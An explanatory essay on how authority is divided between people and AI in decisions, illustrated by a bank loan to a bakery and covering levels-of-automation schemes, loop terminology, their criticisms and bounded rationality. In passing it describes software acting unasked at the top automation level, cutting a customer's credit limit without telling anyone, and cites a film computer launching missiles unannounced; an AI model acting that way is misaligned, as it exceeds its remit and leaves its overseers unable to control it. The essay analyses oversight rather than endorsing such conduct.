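# Human authority in AI-assisted and automated decision-making

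## What does it mean to have authority over a decision that a machine helps to make?

Many organisations now use software in decisions that an employee used to make alone. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to select claims for checking. Sometimes the software only supplies facts, sometimes it recommends an answer that a person accepts or rejects, and sometimes its answer takes effect without anyone looking at the case. Having authority over a decision ordinarily means having the recognised right to settle it. When software takes part, a person can formally keep that right while the outcome depends mostly on the machine. Researchers in management theory, psychology, economics, computer science and law have all studied this gap between formal authority and actual influence.

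Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for a $40,000 loan to replace an oven, and the application goes to a loan officer at the local branch. The bank also has software that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or stop repaying. What the bank lets the software do matters more, at first, than whether it is a simple points formula or a large AI model.

### The stages of a decision

Deciding whether to lend to the bakery takes several kinds of work. Someone or something has to gather information (accounts, tax returns, the owner's credit history), analyse it (how likely is default, and how much would the bank lose?), choose (approve, refuse, or offer less than the owner wants), act on the choice by releasing the money or sending the refusal, and review the result once the loan has gone well or badly or the owner has complained. This list is close to one from Herbert Simon, the American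 political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) gives his phases as intelligence, design, choice and review, where "intelligence" means looking into a problem and "design" means working out possible answers. Engineers who study automation also count carrying out the choice as a separate stage, which makes sense because a machine may carry out a decision it had no part in making.

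A machine can take over any of these stages without the others. The bank might let software collect the accounts and compute the default risk, leave the choice to the officer, and let software pay out the money. The decision right belongs to the choosing stage, but earlier stages limit what the chooser can do with it. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) formalizes this by defining a decision point as a triple (X, I, J) of the options, the information available at the time, and a criterion for ranking the options. A "decider" is any mapping from I to X, so it can be a person, a fixed rule or a neural network. One decision dominates another if its outcome sets the other's options, information or criterion. For example, the head of credit's decision about how much default risk is too much dominates all the loan officer's later decisions about bakeries. The paper therefore distinguishes who decides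 from who may change the decider. A bank can let a machine decide every application while its managers keep the power to retune or replace the machine.

The scheme uses Simon's definition of a decision as a choice among alternatives by someone who compares their consequences. *Making Choices Rational* contrasts this definition with several rival accounts. The organisation theorist James March argued that people in organisations often ask which rule fits their role and the situation, without comparing consequences at all. A loan officer who thinks "we don't lend to food businesses in their first year" is closer to March's picture than to Simon's. Robert Burgelman, who studied the chip maker Intel, described a strategy that had changed long before management formally decided to change it. The stages still help to locate the machine's contribution, but they need not happen in order, and a decision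 need not include all of them.

### Three modes and their variants

In a *human decision*, a person judges the case and decides, and the machine at most supplies information. The officer reads the bakery's accounts, perhaps alongside a credit history that software has fetched, and makes up her mind. In an *AI-assisted decision*, the machine recommends an outcome and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The officer opens the file and sees a recommendation to refuse. In an *automated decision*, the machine's output takes effect without a person judging the case first. The baker fills in an online form and receives a refusal a minute later.

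Whether a machine's output is information, a recommendation or a decision can depend on the rules for using it. A default risk of 12 per cent is information. If the bank's manual advises officers to refuse anything above 10 per cent, the same number is a recommendation, and if officers must follow the manual, it is the decision. The EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

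According to Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, the assisted form is the most common way for people and AI to share work. They attribute this to worries about risk, fairness and accountability, because a statistical model is not guaranteed to be right about a particular case, which matters a good deal in finance, medicine and law.

*Supervised automation* lets the machine decide and act while a person watches and can step in. Li and colleagues give the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, where the AI does the normal driving and remote staff help with unusual cases. At the bank, software would approve loans and an officer monitoring it could stop a payment. In a *joint decision*, person and machine must agree, or a fixed rule combines their judgements, for instance by taking the more confident answer. The bank might require both to approve any loan above $100,000,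 which gives each a veto. In *routing*, a rule sends some cases to the machine and others to a person. Software might decide on small loans to long-standing customers, while the bakery's application goes to the officer. Each case then gets an ordinary human, assisted or automated decision, and whoever writes the rule has a lot of influence over how many of each there are.

One popular idea is to let whichever party is more confident, the person or the machine, make the decision. This works only if each party's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. In an online experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again, though immediate feedback on the right answers weakened the effect. Experienced loan officers might be influenced less.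 But if an officer's confidence partly reflects the machine's, comparing the two gives the bank less information than it appears to.

### What "a human is involved" leaves open

People often describe such systems only as having a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux point out that the phrase is used both for an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and for a manager who could, in theory, overturn a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test. A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. They compare the former to a gate and the latter to a switch. The loan officer is a gate if the bakery's loan waits for her signature, and a switch if the money goes out at five o'clock unless she objects. The numbered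 scales of automation put approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if one were only slightly more automatic, but when the officer is off sick, the loan is delayed in the first case and paid without her review in the second.

This test is a good one, but it does not measure whether the person thinks about the case. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it is. An officer who signs forty recommendations in a morning without opening a file is causally necessary to every one of them, yet nobody has judged the cases, so by the definitions above the decisions are automated even though the officer signed them. To place a system, one has to know both what happens if the person does nothing and whether the person looks at the case, and the org chart will rarely show the second.

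The answer also depends on which decision is in question. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A bank could likewise let software decide whether the bakery qualifies and leave the interest rate to the officer. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a more troubling case, a hiring process in which staff meet to draw up a shortlist and a manager makes the final selection. The staff and manager exercise real judgement, but only over candidates whom an AI ranking has not already excluded. No human ever sees the excluded candidates, so for them the decision was automated. Similarly, if the bank's website turns away low-scoring applicants before a file reaches the branch, its officers can truthfully say that they decide every case they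 receive, even though software has rejected the other applicants.

### The right to decide, influence and responsibility

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action. The paper is about research teams, but its definition also fits a bank. The permission is specific to the action. Our baker's loan officer might be allowed to approve loans up to $50,000 and to recommend larger ones, but not to change the scoring software. Authority is different from influence. Whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decider can shape the outcome without having the right to settle it. If the screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", the bakery will probably not get an offer of $25,000, even though the officer has the right to make one. Effective control over the outcome is called *real authority*,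 and it may lie with whoever supplies the information and the options.

Simon (1946) had drawn a similar line eighty years earlier in *The Proverbs of Administration*. He wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour "irrespective of his own judgment" of its merits. Simon had human superiors in mind, but his definition separates two officers who both followed the machine in every case last month. One read the files and came to agree, while the other signed some refusals despite thinking they were wrong. Only the second accepted the machine's authority in Simon's sense, although the bank gives both the same right to decide and the log doesn't show the difference. Simon thought a description of an organisation should cover both the decisions each person makes and the influences on them. He considered a description of functions and lines of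 authority alone completely inadequate.

A person can be responsible for a decision, meaning they have to answer for the result, without having authority over it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five bank staff whose underwriting software approved or denied loans. The staff had to explain the software's decisions to customers. The study calls this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority has shifted to the AI. The doctors in the same study kept both accountability and authority ("We make the final call", as a radiologist put it). Sixteen interviews can show that the asymmetry occurs in ordinary banking, but not how common it is. Adding an approval step does not necessarily fix the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a person who cannot inspect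 the evidence, ask for further checks or truly override a recommendation may still take the blame for an outcome they could not control.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Work that Simon did well before such machines existed partly explains why an officer who has the right to decide, and the file in front of her, would let a machine settle the matter. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced this work to a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. Two agencies ran the playgrounds jointly and agreed on the aims, but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other, but they could not, because nobody could measure what either activity produced.

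The classical decision-maker in economics knows every option, knows or can compute the consequences of each, and can rank them all on one consistent scale. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) started from people who can do none of this completely. By 1957 he was using the term *bounded rationality* for choice by someone with limited time, attention, information and computing power. His 1946 article had already sorted the limits into skills and habits, values and loyalties, and knowledge. The loan officer has all three kinds: she can read only so fast, she may care more about her branch's lending target than about the bank's losses, and she does not know that a supermarket with its own bakery is about to open across the road.

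Instead of optimising, such a person *satisfices*, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. Simon worked this out in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, using the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. For comparison, he derived the optimal rule in an appendix. Each day's minimum price should equal the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller sets every later minimum optimally. To compute that, the seller needs the probability distribution of offers for all future days, which real sellers don't have. They start high, watch the offers that come in and adjust. The threshold, or aspiration level, tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* stresses that "good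 enough" describes a procedure, including how one searches and when one stops.

The officer might satisfice on evidence by checking that the bakery's profits cover the repayments and that the owner has missed no payments in two years, and then reading no further. She might also satisfice on terms. If $40,000 over five years looks too risky, she tries seven years, finds that tolerable, and never works out whether a smaller loan with a guarantor would have been better. In a month full of strong applicants her standard may rise, so that the bakery's chances depend partly on when it applies. This need not be laziness. The longer she spends on one application, the longer other applicants wait, and Simon allowed that a well-adjusted aspiration level might, in the long run, do as well as optimal choice once the time and effort of searching are counted.

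He also thought that organisations exist largely to cope with these limits, by dividing decisions among specialists and coordinating them through communication and authority. Later, as *Making Choices Rational* recounts, he proposed that people and computers could work together as hybrid systems, each with its own specialised capabilities. On that view, a bank that gives its officer a scoring machine is dividing a decision among specialists, as organisations have always done.

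### How the mode changes the question

The machine saves the officer work, but it also changes which question she spends her limited attention on, depending on the mode.

| Mode | What the loan officer has to answer |
|---|---|
| Human decision | Should the bakery get this loan, and on what terms? |
| AI-assisted decision | Is there good enough reason to depart from "refuse"? |
| Supervised automation | Is anything going wrong that I should stop? |
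| Joint decision | What is my own answer, for the rule to set beside the machine's? |
| Routing | What should happen to the cases that the rule sends to me? |
| Automated decision | Nothing beforehand; perhaps, later, was that outcome acceptable? |

Whoever sets the limits in advance faces another question, which Baum and Laux phrase as whether "the space of permissible decisions" is adequately constrained. It concerns thousands of future bakeries rather than any particular one.

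An officer who satisfices, accepting the first option that seems good enough, searches differently and stops at a different point when a machine has already made a recommendation. To decide the bakery's case herself, she has to go into the accounts to find a good enough option. When the screen already shows "refuse", she looks for a reason to reject it and can reasonably stop once nothing seems wrong. That may take her ten minutes with the tax returns or ten seconds with the summary.

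## How do the main typologies divide authority between people and machines?

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how an operator can control a distant undersea vehicle, with its mechanical arms and sensors, while a computer does part of the job. It listed ten ways to divide the work, at a time when people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. Most later schemes refine that list or try to replace it.

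Some typologies classify systems by who makes a decision, others by who carries it out, who can block it, or how the user spends her time. The same loan system can therefore rank in the middle of one scale and near the top of another, even when both are applied correctly.

### Ten levels of automation

| Level | Arrangement | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task | The officer reads the accounts, decides and pays out |
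| 2 | The computer sets out the options | Software lists the terms the bakery could have |
| 3 | The computer sets out the options and suggests one | It lists the terms and marks "refuse" as the best answer |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person chooses whether to perform it | It shows only "refuse", and the officer writes the letter or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves | The refusal goes out when she presses "accept" |
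| 6 | The computer selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole task, then tells the person | She receives a list of yesterday's refusals |
| 8 | The computer does the whole task and tells the person only if asked | She can look the refusals up |
| 9 | The computer does the whole task and tells the person only if it decides to | It alerts her to refusals that it classes as unusual |
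| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | It reopens an old loan that nobody asked about and cuts the credit limit |

Up to level 4, the levels differ mostly in who finds the options and narrows them down. If the officer does nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 the machine decides and acts in every case, and the levels differ mainly in whether anyone is told. Levels 1 and 2 are human decisions, levels 3 to 5 are AI-assisted, level 6 is supervised automation, and levels 7 and above are automated decisions.

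The scale does not measure whether a person can undo a result. An officer who receives yesterday's refusals might be able to reverse them or only read them, and both arrangements are level 7. The baker would probably care more about whether the officer can reverse a refusal than about the difference between levels 7 and 10.

Anyone who reports a level also has to say which version of the scale they used. Slides from a workshop on satellite ground systems, GSAW (2020), give the 1978 wording, in which the computer suggests one option at level 3. In the version Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. A screen that recommends "refuse" and leaves the rest to the officer is therefore level 3 in the 1978 version and level 4 in the 2000 version.

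### A level for each function

In their 2000 paper, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens replaced the single number for a whole system with a separate level of automation for each of four functions. An essay by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for the STS Roundtable lists these functions as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system is therefore described by a profile of four levels.

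The model can be applied to the bank by checking how much the officer still does in each function. Acquisition is highly automated if software fetches the tax returns and credit history, and less so if she also visits the shop. Analysis is highly automated if software computes the default risk and she has no practical way to recompute it. The ten levels fit the choosing function most directly, where a recommendation that takes effect when she approves it is level 5. Carrying out the choice is highly automated if software then sends the letter or the money.

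The profile distinguishes between systems that the single number lumps together. Suppose two banks both wait for the officer's approval, but one gives her the bakery's full accounts and the other gives her a three-line summary written by software. Choosing is level 5 at both banks, but at the second, much of the real authority lies in acquisition and analysis, where the software determines what she will know about the bakery.

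Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of automated systems, arranges functions in a grid. In her SINTEF slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the rows are military functions such as guidance and targeting, and the columns are levels of automation from fully manual to full autonomy. She adds that the level for a given task can change over time as needs dictate. For example, a bank might automate a decision in December, when half the branch's staff are on holiday, and return it to its officers in January.

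### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter scheme places a person *in* the loop (Baum and Laux's gate), *on* the loop (their switch) or *out of* the loop. A person is out of the loop if the result takes effect before she can approve or stop it, as when the baker gets an instant refusal online. The scheme classifies only by control over the result, so it does not cover who found the options or analysed the accounts.

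*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) collects several positions that other authors have added further from the loop. A person *near* the loop learns of each decision, and a person *aware of* the loop can ask about it. Both are outside the loop in terms of control, since knowing about a decision does not stop it.

Researchers who study operators also use "out of the loop" in a different sense, for someone who has lost track of what an automated system is doing and would struggle to take over. An officer with a veto is on the loop by design but may be out of the loop in this second sense by the two-hundredth file of the afternoon.

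### Who decides first

Management researchers focus more on how an organisation combines human and AI decisions than on what one operator can do at a screen. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) distinguishes three structures. Under full delegation, the AI decides alone. In a sequential hybrid, a human decision becomes input for the AI, or the reverse. In an aggregated structure, people and the AI each decide, and the organisation combines their answers.

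Sequential hybrids can start with either software or people, and the order determines who can exclude an applicant. If software cuts 300 applications to 40 and an officer chooses among those, the bakery's application can be rejected without anyone having looked at it. If officers pick 40 promising applications and software divides the month's lending budget among them, a person has looked at every application, but software makes the final choice. The term "hybrid" covers both, so the baker can't tell from it whether a person looked at the application or made the final choice.

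Shrestha and colleagues compare human and AI decision-making on five factors: how precisely one can specify what to search for, how well people can interpret the decision and the process behind it, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision must be made, and whether it can be replicated. A loan officer can compare a handful of loan terms, while software can compare thousands. A points formula also gives two identical bakeries the same answer, which an officer may not do. This consistency no longer holds for all AI. Doshi and Moore point out that generative AI, which produces text or other content from a user's prompt, can give different outputs for the same prompt, so two identical bakeries might get different answers.

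### Schemes in which either side can hold the decision right

The 1978 scale starts with a person doing the whole job and gives more of it to the machine at each level. Doshi and Moore start with a human and an AI, either of which may have the right to decide while the other contributes. Decision-making authority is one of eight dimensions they use to describe a task, and they divide it into 20 types, ten in which the human decides and ten in which the AI does. Their "augmentation" level rises as the AI contributes more to a person's decision, and their "automation" level rises as a person contributes less to the AI's decision.

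| What the other side does | A person holds the decision right | The AI holds the decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Offers many options | Augmentation 10 | Automation 1 |
| Offers a few options | Augmentation 9 | Automation 2 |
| Offers one option | Augmentation 8 | Automation 3 |
| Must approve | Augmentation 7 | Automation 4 |
| Can veto | Augmentation 6 | Automation 5 |
| Learns of the decision | Augmentation 5 | Automation 6 |
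| Learns of it on request | Augmentation 4 | Automation 7 |
| Learns of it if the decider chooses | Augmentation 3 | Automation 8 |
| Never learns of it | Augmentation 2 | Automation 9 |
| Gives no help | Augmentation 1 | Automation 10 |

The column for human deciders includes arrangements that the 1978 scale cannot express, because on that scale only people can stop computers. Banks have plenty of software that can stop an employee. Suppose the officer approves the bakery's loan and a fraud filter then has to clear the payment. She holds the decision right, but the software must approve, which is augmentation 7. If the payment goes out unless the filter blocks it, the arrangement is augmentation 6.

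Other rows of the table cover who learns of the decision. Doshi and Moore observe that if the officer never records why she lent to the bakery, the AI cannot use that decision for training. On the other side of the table, they name automation 9 after WOPR, the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that starts a missile launch sequence without informing anyone.

Doshi and Moore apply the scheme to two studies of call centres. In Jia and colleagues' study, an AI voice agent made the outbound calls for a financial product, and no human intervened until it had produced a list of interested customers, so Doshi and Moore code the AI's decision rights as high. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the AI suggested responses that human agents could use or ignore, so they code its decision rights as lower. Without coding like this, a reader might take the two studies as evidence about the same thing,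 because both are about "AI in call centres".

To use the table, though, one must already know who holds the decision right. When software proposes "refuse" and the officer has to approve it, either she decides with one option from the AI (augmentation 8), or the AI decides subject to her approval (automation 4). The buttons and the sequence of events are the same in both cases, so only the bank's rules or habits determine which one applies.

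### What the user of an agent does

An AI agent is software, built on AI models, that takes actions such as opening websites or running code. A single request can involve hundreds of small choices, which makes it hard to say who made "the" decision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capability.

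To show this, they keep one agent and one request fixed (a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy) and vary only the design:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the work, and the agent helps on demand or proposes actions for her to approve, for example by suggesting search terms or completing code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent divide the tasks between them. She can edit the agent's work and take over any part of it.
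- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does most of the work and asks for her expertise and preferences. She can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts her only when it cannot continue, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action.
- **Observer (level 5).** She can read the activity log and press an emergency switch that stops everything.

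Their examples from mid-2025 include Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2 (where the user is a collaborator), Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

The distinction between consultant and approver is the useful one for a bank. In Feng and colleagues' example, an approver-level agent picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, while a consultant-level agent may ask what the user wants the report to achieve. Similarly, an approver-level agent might show the loan officer "Refuse. Confirm?", while a consultant-level agent might invite her to add what she knows about the owner that the software can't find in the accounts.

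Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can access all of a bank's systems but stops for permission at every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Concerns about what a system could do and concerns about who is watching it may therefore be about different properties.

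Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, drop the idea that an agent has a fixed level at all. In their model of software teams,

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern),

so the same agent can have one level while drafting a prototype and a lower one in a regulated product. The level depends on which of four kinds of authority the agent has in that situation. It may be allowed to carry out an assigned task, to split the task up, to start new tasks, and to rearrange the collaboration itself. A "passive tool" (AL0) and a "suggestive assistant" (AL1) have none of these, though the assistant may offer suggestions for a person to confirm. A "delegated executor" (AL2) may only carry out assigned tasks. A "proactive actor" (AL3) may also split tasks and start new ones within its assigned work, and an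 "autonomous orchestrator" (AL4) may do everything, including changing who works on what.

At the bank, software that decides the bakery's application when it arrives is a delegated executor. If it opens reviews of existing loans on its own initiative, it is a proactive actor. If it can change which applications go to a human officer, it is at the top level, because it controls how much the officers decide. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the model with one multi-agent tool for analysing software requirements and present it as a vision for future research, so it is too early to know whether working teams would find the levels usable. Still, the power to change how decisions are divided between people and software deserves its own category, which the older scales lack.

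### One loan system on seven schemes

In two versions of the same system, software collects the bakery's papers, estimates the default risk, selects an outcome and sends the letter or the money. In the signature version, the software sends nothing until the officer approves, and she may change the outcome. In the five o'clock version, it sends the letter or the money at five unless she stops it.

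| Scheme | Sorts by | Signature version | Five o'clock version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who selects, who acts, who hears about it | Level 5 of 10 | Level 6 of 10 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The level of each function | Choosing at 5; the other three functions high | Choosing at 6; the other three functions high |
| In, on or out of the loop | What happens if the person does nothing | In | On |
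| Shrestha and colleagues | How the two decisions combine | AI-to-human sequence | AI-to-human sequence if she reviews the case; otherwise full delegation |
| Doshi and Moore | Who holds the decision right, and what the other side does | Augmentation 8 or automation 4 | Automation 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | What the user does | Approver, level 4 of 5 | No exact place |
| Hasan and colleagues | Which kinds of authority the AI has | AL2 | AL2 |

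The codings differ most visibly on approval, which Sheridan and Verplank put in the middle of their scale and Feng and colleagues put one step from the top. They differ because on the 1978 scale the person approves the one action under discussion, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the person approves a few consequential actions in a long task and the agent makes all the other choices alone. The loan officer fits the first description if the bakery's loan counts as a single decision, and the second if the choices about which documents to request, which figures to trust and which risks to mention also count.

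A veto is harder to classify. The loop scheme clearly distinguishes it from approval, but Feng and colleagues have no role for someone who can stop a single result by objecting to it. Their approver has to say yes before a consequential action, and their observer can only shut the whole agent down. Hasan and colleagues place both level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto) of the 1978 scale in the range of a delegated executor. A bank could therefore replace approval with a veto without changing its software's AL number, and a policy that says "no system above AL2" would not prevent the change.

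Doshi and Moore's two classifications of the signature version are harder to reconcile. The bank will say that the officer holds the decision right, which makes it augmentation 8. A visitor who watched her approve every recommendation for a month might classify it as automation 4. The bank is describing formal authority and the visitor real authority, and the scheme has a category for each but no rule for choosing between them.

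Of the seven codings, only the one for Shrestha and colleagues depends on whether the officer opens the file, and only in the five o'clock version, where it is unclear whether an unused veto counts as a decision.

### The case against levels

The most prominent criticism of levels came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" for unmanned vehicles, concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process", and recommended that the department abandon the levels. The board argued that designers who treated the levels as a road map concentrated on the machine and neglected how it would work with its operator. It also objected that one level cannot describe a system for a whole mission, since at any moment some functions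 may require a human in the loop while the operator has delegated others.

The second objection is right that one level cannot describe a whole system. The bank's website may reject low-scoring applicants instantly (level 7 or higher), while its software recommends an outcome for the rest and waits for approval (level 5) and an officer sets the interest rate herself (level 1). Averaging these levels would make no sense. But the objection is much weaker against labelling one function at one moment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had given each function its own level twelve years before the board reported, and Endsley's grid lets the levels change over time.

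With profiles, it is often impossible to say which of two systems is more automated. If each of four functions had ten levels and two profiles were picked at random, the chance that the first was at least as high as the second would be 0.55 on any one function and 0.55⁴, or about 9 per cent, on all four. Counting both directions, roughly 18 per cent of pairs can be ranked. To rank the other 82 per cent, someone has to decide how much weight to give automated analysis relative to automated choice, and none of the schemes provides those weights. A regulator who wants a simple threshold will be tempted to go back to a single number.

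The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with a framework that asks designers to allocate each cognitive function explicitly and to examine the result from three angles. The first is the chain of command, which for a drone runs from the vehicle's operator through the section leader to the mission commander, and for a bank might run from the loan officer through the branch manager to the head of credit. The second is the phases of the mission, because a division of labour that suits routine flight may not suit a sudden change of target. The third is trade-offs, such as a system being more precise in familiar situations but brittle in new ones. A loan-default model fitted to ten years of low interest rates is brittle in this way. The framework makes designers write down more of what matters, but it is a list of things to examine and doesn't produce descriptions that people could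 use to compare systems. The board based its criticism of levels on its reading of the studies and its observations of practice, which are decent evidence that levels had been misused but weaker evidence that projects go better without them.

A different objection is that the levels are not equal steps. On the 1978 scale, going from 5 to 6 reverses what happens if the officer says nothing, whereas going from 7 to 8 changes only whether the officer gets a list or has to look it up. "One level more automated" can therefore describe a large change or a small one. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one agent can earn money entirely on its own and another can do it only if the user clicks "approve". The agents are a level apart, but if the user will click anyway, the risks are similar.

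The order of the levels may also be an unreliable guide to performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people work on a simulated control task while a computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, those who had left the actions to the computer recovered less well. Performance was also worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. If performance followed the order of the levels, the shared arrangement should have fallen between those two, so a bank cannot assume that an intermediate level of automation will produce intermediate performance.

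In the STS Roundtable essay, Shneiderman objects that a line from all-human to all-computer can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. If the officer had software that instantly recalculated the bakery's default risk for any loan size, term or guarantor she typed in, the analysis would be more automated than before, and she would have more control over the terms. The newer schemes only partly avoid this problem. Doshi and Moore allow either the person or the machine to decide, but within each column, more autonomy for the decider still means less involvement for the contributor. Feng and colleagues still rank their five roles on one line.

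Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that the level descriptions had "been taken more seriously than were expected". In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers the charge that the levels gave designers no guidance by saying that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. Its purpose was to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not. This is a fair defence of the report, which achieved its purpose, but it does not help people who later used the levels for design, and it concedes much of the Defense Science Board's complaint.

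Kaber has tried to keep the levels useful for design. His paper on the subject opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber (2019) summarizes that work in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, arguing that designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level and using the car industry's levels of driving automation as an example. For the bank, a description of the level at which "the officer approves" would include how long officers spend on a file, what they check, and how often they notice a mistaken refusal.

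The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic objection in their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and ask why design guidance remains tied to a model of "questionable predictive value". Their subtitle suggests "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Comparing officers across branches could test the objection. If officers at level 5 behave much alike wherever they work, and differently from officers at level 6, then adding Kaber's accounts would make the levels worth keeping. If they differ more from branch to branch than they do from officers at level 6, the level explains little and designers should look at workload, targets and what is on the screen. The 1999 experiment gives Jamieson and Skraaning some support,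 since its results depended on which function the computer took over, but it tested only thirty people on one simulated task, which is not enough to decide the question for banks.

Feng and colleagues propose checking a system's label against what the system does. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A change to the tools or the environment could require a new certificate. To assign the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help from a user. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it reached that rate.

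This test is more informative than a developer's description, but it does not quite measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. An incompetent agent built to run without consulting anyone would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low level, but it could still run alone once a customer had installed it. The test measures how much human involvement the agent needs to succeed, and a bank also has to find out how much involvement the agent will wait for before acting. Neither measurement shows how carefully the officer will look when the agent does stop and ask her.

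## How does bounded rationality explain what people do with a machine's recommendation?

How carefully the loan officer checks a recommendation depends partly on how much time and effort checking takes, and she will usually find that the machine was right. An officer with forty files and one morning has to choose which to open, and the mode of decision affects that choice.

In an AI-assisted decision, a person has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. Under supervised automation, they have to decide when to check the machine's work. In an automated decision, the choice comes earlier, when someone decides whether to hand such cases to the machine. Psychologists have run well-known experiments on all of these problems. Participants were mostly solving different problems, so the findings, called automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, are less contradictory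 than they sound.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose the officer can either accept a recommendation or check it first. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the check. A check pays if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a check finds 60 per cent of its errors, and each check takes $8 of a bank officer's time. A wrong decision costs the bank $1,000, but the officer bears only about $200 of that, through a smaller bonus and an awkward talk with her manager. Her expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6, which is less than $8, so she accepts the recommendation unchecked. The bank's expected gain is 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30, so it would want her to check. She has reasoned correctly about her own interests,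 which differ from the bank's.

A check breaks even when the machine's error rate, p, equals c / (d × L), which is 6.7 per cent for the officer and 1.3 per cent for the bank. At error rates between these two, checking is worthwhile for the bank but not for the officer. If p falls to 1 per cent, the expected gain from a check drops to $1.20 for her and $6 for the bank, both less than the check costs, so neither has a reason to check.

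The officer therefore checks a better machine less, which can leave the bank worse off. When the machine is wrong 7 per cent of the time, she gains $8.40 from checking a file, so she checks every one and misses 2.8 errors per hundred files. If the bank switches to the 5 per cent machine, she stops checking and all five errors per hundred get through. The bank's average cost per case, including her time, rises from $36 to $50.

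The same arithmetic can justify a quick look when a full check isn't worthwhile. If a glance at the summary costs $2 and finds 30 per cent of errors, it gains the officer $3. The arithmetic can also justify checking only some files. The average error rate of 5 per cent might combine routine files, which make up nine-tenths of the total and where the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, with unusual files, where it is wrong 32 per cent of the time. A full check of an unusual file gains her $38.40, so if she can recognise the unusual files, she should check those fully and accept the machine's recommendation on the rest.

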